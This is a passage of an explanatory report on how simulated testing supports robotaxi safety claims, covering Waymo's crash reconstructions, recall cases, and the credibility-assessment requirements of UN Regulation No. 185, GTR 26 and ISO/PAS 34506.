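The team tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car cuts across. With the same settings, the model also closely matched human behaviour in a third situation, when a car pulls out at an intersection without yielding.

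The detailed human data for the second and third situations came from driving simulators. The standard for a simulated robotaxi is therefore based partly on how people drive in simulators, where they may react differently because nobody can get hurt. The data on braking strength came from real roads.

Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, without hand-coded rules, but the published research model used rules chosen for each situation, such as staying in lane or yielding. Schumann and colleagues considered a general version feasible but left it out to save computation. Waymo's internal version may differ from the published model. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test it.

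### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

The fullest public example of Waymo's method is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo. They looked at all 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, chosen because Waymo's robotaxis operated there.

Waymo's researchers obtained records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then excluded crashes that involved motorcycles or heavy vehicles, or that happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or in places without a usable map, which left 72. In simulations of these crashes, the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system, replaced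 one of the first two drivers involved. Some crashes allowed a test in both roles, so there were 91 simulations in total.

The scene came from a 3D map that a Waymo car had recorded, including buildings and trees. The team shifted the Waymo Driver's starting position from the original car's so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the human had been driving 20 mph over the limit, a car that kept to the limit would arrive later and avoid the crash only because of timing. The other road user kept to the reconstructed path and did not brake or swerve.

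Each simulation ran five times, and the team reported the worst outcome.

| Role of the Waymo Driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, whose unexpected action caused the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the initiator role, the Waymo Driver avoided every crash by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for gaps in traffic. This is evidence that it does not repeat these human mistakes, but, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, not that it makes no new ones.

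In the three unchanged crashes, another car hit the Waymo Driver from behind. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path. The Waymo Driver cut its impact speed by 8 to 26 mph, and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in the worst case and from 11% to 0.7% in the best.

A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), compared the responder results with NIEON. Of the 36 crashes that were not rear-end collisions, the Waymo Driver had avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre. The other 16 required hard braking or steering.

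| | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON crashed in the same four cases as the Waymo Driver and in two more. This count alone is weak evidence that the Waymo Driver is better, because if the two were equally good, both differing cases would still favour it one time in four. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, since the Waymo Driver had the lower risk in all six cases, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to react before the impact.

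The comparison covers only the last moments. NIEON takes over at the speed and position that the Waymo Driver had chosen, so the comparison cannot show whether a careful human would have approached more slowly. The results are also old. Waymo first released the follow-up in 2022, and its figures for the Waymo Driver come from the 2021 study, which used software from February of that year.

### What Waymo has published about accuracy

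The result depends on whether the simulated car detects other road users as early as a real one would. Scanlon and colleagues designed their sensor simulation to reproduce average sensor performance. They report validating it against recorded sensor data but give no error figures. A simulator of average performance could easily leave out a lapse like the one at GoMentum Station, where the real car hit the dummy after losing track of it for at least a second.

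The reconstructions also contain little traffic beyond the vehicles in the crash, so parked vans, for example, do not block the view. All the roads were dry. However, the follow-up set each software module's delay near the slow end of its range, and the simulations left out the braking that a real driver in the other car would often have done. Both choices make the Waymo Driver's results worse.

The five repeated runs gave nearly identical injury risks, which is evidence of repeatability but not of accuracy.

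None of these publications gives a rate of false confidence or false alarms. Waymo tests on tracks as well as in simulation, so it could compare matched runs as Fremont and colleagues did, with far more data. Waymo's announcement of the World Model doesn't include such a comparison either. Published comparisons would form part of the credibility assessment covered by UN Regulation No. 185 and ISO/PAS 34506.

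NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's published figures from the road, which show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries. It also reports that two independent analyses support the company's claim that its cars are safer. These results are good evidence about the cars but only indirect evidence about the simulator, because fewer crashes could also result from good sensors or a cautious choice of streets.

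### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues that the robotaxi industry has no scientific method for proving safety. He made the argument in an interview by Xiao Yisi (肖逸思), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai published in October 2026. Asked about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, Sifakis called them technically meaningless. The article does not name the company, and Waymo's announcement refers only to billions of miles.

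He demands that developers tie simulated miles to real ones and state the conditions, such as weather, roads and vehicle configuration. Most importantly, he demands a theory of coverage, which would establish that the tests include every dangerous type of situation. Testers of ordinary software can check which branches of a program their tests have run, but nobody has an equivalent list of traffic situations.

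Ten billion simulated miles is more than the 8.8 billion in RAND's calculation, but RAND's miles are a sample of real driving. If a simulator never includes a flooded highway, simulated testing will not reveal a failure there, however many miles it covers.

Sifakis recommends checking each of about 15 driving manoeuvres separately and then in combination, which he considers harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs, before any change in weather or traffic. He also has an interest in the industry, since he became chief scientific adviser to an AI centre at Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company with robotaxi plans, in June 2026.

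Waymo's researchers partly agree. Scanlon and colleagues write that human crashes do not reveal every way an automated car could cause one, and that no single method is sufficient. Waymo therefore also uses hazard analysis, large-scale virtual driving and gradual expansion. It reasons that software that does at least as well as an attentive human across a broad set of conflicts should reduce harm. Sifakis would ask how anyone knows that the set is broad enough.

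The Chandler study meets his second demand much better than a mileage total does, because readers can check the speed limits, the excluded crashes and the assumptions about other drivers. It does not meet the third demand, and the paper contains no claim that it does.

### Recalls as a check

Failures on the road are one test of coverage. In the United States, a company files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) even when it can fix the fault with a software update.

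| Failure | How it came to light | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | field monitoring, television footage, school district | software update in November 2025 | most incidents in a 2026 inquiry came after the update |
| Entering a flooded road, April 2026 | an empty robotaxi drove into the water | limits on where and when cars drive | a final remedy was in development in May |
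| Entering closed freeway construction zones, April 2026 | road events in Phoenix and San Francisco | software update in June | freeway ban in California and a new recall in November |
| Misjudging police traffic control, 2026 | a collision | software update completed on 6 November | recall filed on 19 November |

The school bus case is the most informative. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the problem to software released from August 2025. On 22 September, a robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The Austin school district counted 19 violations in all. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said that software updates had made its cars perform better than human drivers in these situations.

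A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Simulation probably gave false confidence if it supported the claim of better-than-human performance. Otherwise, Waymo has not explained what evidence supported that claim.

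Waymo's conflict tests would not necessarily have caught the fault, because they count collisions and injuries. A robotaxi can illegally pass a school bus without causing either, and Waymo reported no injuries from the incidents.

The flood supports Sifakis's point about coverage more directly. Waymo's World Model announcement in February included a generated scene of a flooded suburban street. In April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a robotaxi on a real road with a 40 mph limit detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove in. The perception system had recognised the hazard, so more realistic images of water would not have changed the decision. A useful test would have combined deep water with a faster road, and the February demonstration is not evidence that Waymo had run one.

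The Chandler study excluded freeways, so it did not cover the construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports 13 such events. In the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo says the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred its cars from freeways in November after repeated incidents, and that Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide.

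These cases only partly support Sifakis's conclusion. Waymo's cars can break particular rules and still injure fewer people than human drivers do, and the company's road record is evidence of safety even without a theory of coverage. That evidence is strongest for common crashes. Waymo has still driven too few miles to draw firm conclusions about deaths, so that part of the safety case depends more on simulation, and Sifakis's objection carries the most weight there.

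A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 also shows the limits of the human standard. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a robotaxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to Motor1, Waymo claims that an attentive human would have hit the child considerably harder. If Waymo used the NIEON method, its simulated human also approached at 17 mph. Federal investigators could reasonably ask whether a careful driver would have driven that fast beside a double-parked car near a school.

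No public account of these recalls describes simulation finding the fault. The flood report does not mention simulation, and Waymo first responded by restricting driving. Recall reports mainly describe the defect, the events and the remedy, so engineers may have reproduced the failures in simulation without the reports mentioning it. Waymo could publish such evidence by rerunning the school bus encounters in simulation with the old software and reporting how many violations recurred. It could then repeat the test with the updated software and compare the result with how its cars behaved on the road after the update.

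## UN Regulation No. 185 and ISO/PAS 34506: when regulators accept simulated tests

Waymo chooses which evidence about its simulator to publish, but manufacturers seeking approval for automated vehicles in Europe or Japan will soon have to convince an authority that their simulators are accurate enough. The requirement comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the forum approved two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

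### Two treaties with different effects

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, describes the technical requirements of the two texts as the same, but the texts differ in legal effect.

R185 belongs to a 1958 treaty based on type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the result. The regulation is legally still a draft, although press reports said it was adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. Members that object, or give notice that they will not apply it, are exempt.

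Even then, individual states have to issue approvals before a driverless car can go on the road, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the minutes on *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote imposes no duty on carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start the process of bringing all or part of the text into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

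### What a maker must submit

Both texts require a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The evidence for the safety case must come from simulation, track tests and public roads. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on them.

According to AUTOCRYPT, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver in the conditions it was designed for. The maker chooses the scenarios that support this claim. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm blog post, authorities audit whether those scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. An annex to the draft text partly helps with this by listing the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

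The rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. This lets them cover future designs, but two authorities could judge the same replica differently, and under the 1958 treaty other countries would recognise the more lenient decision.

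Governments are drafting guidance to reduce such differences. It covers the credibility of simulation but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote should follow in March.

### Credibility assessment, step by step

A credibility assessment is the evidence that a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. European regulators have used the idea for several years. The European Commission announced criteria for judging results from virtual tools in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, and United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has an annex on credibility assessment. From October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority, the Commission's research centre and Siemens worked through each step of such an assessment for a car that parks itself.

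The maker writes down what the simulation is for. An amendment that governments voted on together with GTR 26 requires makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the programs and models that together produce a result), according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, a replica of a junction on a dry day might be good enough to test whether a car gives way, but not whether it finds lane lines in the rain.

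To validate a simulation, the maker runs the same tests in simulation and in reality. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that under the draft GTR, makers must explain any discrepancies. The order of the tests also matters, because a maker who already knows the physical result can adjust the model until it fits, and the match then proves little about the model's accuracy. SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), a set of slides on crash simulation, proposes simulating the approval test before running it physically.

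According to rFpro, the maker must also list assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and estimate the numerical error, which the computation introduces even if every model is right. For example, at 10 frames a second, a simulated detection can be up to 0.1 seconds late, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.39 m. The maker can estimate this effect by halving the time step and checking how much the result changes. The maker then measures the models' own errors, which are usually larger, by comparing the simulation with track tests.

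SVS FEM's list of credibility elements includes release management and the origin of the input data. A validation result applies only to the versions of the game engine, map, sensor model and driving software that were tested. CARLA's newer branch, for example, computes exposure and motion blur differently from the older one, so a night test validated on one is weak evidence for the other. After each change, the maker has to decide which validation comparisons to repeat and record the reason.

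**Staff and process.** The same list includes the team's experience, which matters because an inexperienced tester may not know that CARLA's satellite receiver reports exact positions by default.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a weakness in these steps. It compares five approaches, including the EU's, which it considers a useful baseline but general and qualitative. All five assess single models, while a replica combines a renderer, a sensor model, a vehicle model and simulated traffic, and there is no agreed way to combine the credibility of the parts. Errors in different parts can also cancel out in the validation tests and reappear under other conditions. If the virtual headlights are too dim and the virtual camera has too little noise, the replica could match every track test at 30 km/h and still be wrong at 50 km/h.

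### What ISO/PAS 34506 adds

R185 requires credible test environments, and ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives a common method for assessing the virtual ones. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published it in autumn 2026 as a publicly available specification, a quicker and more provisional type of document than a full standard. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels:

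- *Performance* concerns how well the environment does its job. For a replica, this would include how often its verdicts match those of a track.
- *Development process* concerns how the maker built it. DrivIng's replica has over 31,000 objects that people placed by hand, and an assessor could ask who checked them and against what.
- *Usage* concerns how people run it. Chance and colleagues found that CARLA's results varied more when the computer was over 75% busy, so a well-built simulator can give unreliable results on an overloaded server.

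A good score on one level cannot make up for a bad one on another. An accurate replica is no use to a team that tests outside the replica's scope, and a careful process can still produce an inaccurate camera model.

Highways News reports that ISO/PAS 34506 can support the evidence for R185 approval but does not replace the regulation's own requirements. A manufacturer with a qualified simulator therefore still has to argue that the simulator suits the particular claim.

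Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who co-led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, also co-wrote the studies of mechanism parity. An assessor who compares only performance-level outputs would not notice if a network relied on different parts of the real and simulated images. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated-driving developer that contributed to the specification, hopes the specification will evolve to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests that neural reconstructions and generated streets may need further rules.

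### An invented example: pedestrians at night

The maker, the car and all the measurements in this example are invented. The maker wants to replace most of its night-time track tests with tests on a simulated replica of the same track. It claims that on a dry, unlit road, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects a crossing adult early enough to stop.

At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 m during a half-second delay and another 16.1 m while braking at 6 m/s², so it must detect the pedestrian at least 23 m away.

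The maker measures the real camera's gain and read noise at each night-time setting. Suppose a dark coat gives 12 electrons per pixel, the road behind it gives 8, and the read noise is 5 electrons. The difference of 4 electrons is then 0.48 times the total noise (4 / √(12 + 8 + 2 · 5²)). If the simulated camera has a read noise of only 2 electrons, the ratio rises to 0.76. The pedestrian then stands out 58% more in the simulated image than in the real one, and the simulated car will probably detect the coat earlier than the real car would.

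Matching these two numbers is not enough, because the camera's own software also changes the noise. The maker would do best to run that software on the simulated raw data, then compare detections frame by frame on paired real and rendered images.

*Geometry.* The maker surveys the road, the kerbs and the path of the dummy, and reports the errors in centimetres. For night tests, it also has to measure the height and aim of the headlights. Suppose they sit 65 cm above the road and the upper edge of the dipped beam falls by 1 cm per metre. The beam then lights a pedestrian 30 m away up to a height of 35 cm. If the virtual headlights point half a degree too high, it reaches 61 cm. The replica would light the pedestrian's knees when only the shins are lit on the track, even though every object is in the right place.

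*Behaviour.* The maker runs 40 tests both ways, with the real software driving the car. On average, the simulated car detects the pedestrian 2 m further away than the real car does, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a bound that covers 95% of runs with 95% confidence lies 2.13 standard deviations above the average for 40 pairs:

2 + 2.13 · 1.5 = 5.2 m

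The maker has to use 28.2 m as the pass mark in the replica, instead of 23 m. If the simulated car detects someone at 26 m, the maker has to repeat that test on the track.

The maker must also compare what happens after detection, because detection distances alone would not have shown the planner's hesitation at GoMentum Station. The maker repeats each simulation perhaps 20 times to average out random variation.

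The maker could check the verdicts directly by taking tests that pass in the replica and running them on the track. If 59 independent tests all pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of simulated passes are false (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). As with Cam2Sim in Munich, though, this proves little about the simulator if the real car never fails. The maker therefore also needs harder tests, with darker clothes and higher speeds, in which the real car sometimes detects the pedestrian too late.

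All this takes around a hundred track runs, so the replica saves no runs if the maker had planned only sixty. It becomes useful when the maker wants to test thousands of combinations of clothing, speed and walking direction, or to repeat the tests for every software version. Each version that changes how the camera's images look would need some new track runs.

An authority could reasonably accept the replica as evidence for this claim, but should not accept it for rain, children or another road. R185 also requires track and road evidence alongside simulation, so the maker could reduce its track tests but not drop them. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests under the draft GTR. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026, the European Commission would let authorities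 run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope of the toolchain.

The rules give the least support to the size of the safety margin in the example, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether 5.2 m is enough. Regulators are separately discussing whether makers may use simulation in place of the physical tests in other UN regulations, and the United Kingdom and the Commission have a proposal based on R185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins are still unresolved, as are the qualifications that authorities need to judge them.

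### China, the EU and the United States

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | draft, due to enter into force at the end of January 2027 | makers seeking approval in member states that apply it |
| GTR 26 | established on 24 June 2026 | nobody until a country puts it into national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force | makers seeking EU approval for fully automated vehicles |
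| China's GB 44721-2026 | in force from July 2027 | makers of automated vehicles for the Chinese market |
| US federal law | NHTSA voted for GTR 26 but need not adopt it | makers certify their own vehicles |

GB 44721-2026 is a mandatory Chinese standard for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national rule followed the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. A Chinese method for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules illustrates how detailed such provisions can be. GlobalAutoRegs describes its 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads.

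Detailed criteria make it easier to compare two makers, and a long list of traffic rules could catch a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. But makers may tune their software, or their simulator, to the listed tests. The UN approach avoids this problem but depends more on how well the assessor understands simulation.

The EU already approves driverless vehicles but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Here too, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

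In the United States, no authority approves a car's driving system before sale, as authorities do under R185. According to NHTSA slides from December 2025, the federal government handles safety standards, exemptions and defect investigations, while states set rules on licensing, traffic and permits. A vehicle that doesn't meet the federal standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption for commercial use. NHTSA has asked for comments on interim guidance for such exemptions.

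A maker could use simulated results to support an exemption, a state permit or its defence in a defect investigation, but the GTR's credibility requirements do not bind it in those cases. The title of rFpro's article is too broad, because simulation becomes a legal requirement only where R185 or a national version of the GTR applies. rFpro sells simulators, so it has an interest in the stronger claim.

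### Are tests against deliberate attacks required?

Both UN texts require manufacturers to address cybersecurity, but the dirty road patch attack involves no hacking. The attacker changes the road, and the car's electronics work as designed.

AUTOCRYPT's summary doesn't mention altered signs or road markings, although the company sells protection against vehicle attacks and would have had reason to mention such a test. The summary describes cybersecurity as a responsibility over the vehicle's whole life, in line with UN Regulation No. 155. That regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A lawyer could argue that a sticker on a stop sign manipulates a camera in the same way, or that it doesn't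 count because the sign is not part of the vehicle. The regulation doesn't mention printed patterns or altered lane markings, so whether it covers them depends on the authority.

The EU's rules for self-parking cars come closer to covering attacks on perception. These cars may use markers in the car park to find their position, and the maker must ensure that any information the car relies on from outside the vehicle is secure. This requirement seems to apply if somebody covers or copies a marker, but it does not extend to lane paint on a public street.

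The safety rules also require a maker to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and signs with graffiti or stickers are common enough to count. It is harder to say whether an optimised attack pattern is foreseeable. Researchers have published such attacks for years, but there is little evidence that they work on commercial cars. An authority could still ask for a test of one, since it may demand additional tests.

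The related ISO guidance does not fill this gap. BSI's *Road vehicles*, the British edition of a framework for scenario-based testing of automated driving, excludes cybersecurity and misuse from its scope. A company that assigns safety to one department and cybersecurity to another could therefore follow both sets of rules without either department testing how the vehicle responds to a road painted to fool it.

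If an authority accepted simulated attack tests, the maker would need a separate credibility assessment for them. The replica in the invented example reproduces dark coats in headlights, but that is no evidence that it reproduces printed ink. The maker would have to photograph printed patterns with the real camera, at driving distances and in several kinds of light, and compare the detections with those in the replica. It would also have to justify its search method, because a search that uses a poorly chosen score can miss attacks that another score would find, as happened to Boloor and colleagues on straight roads.
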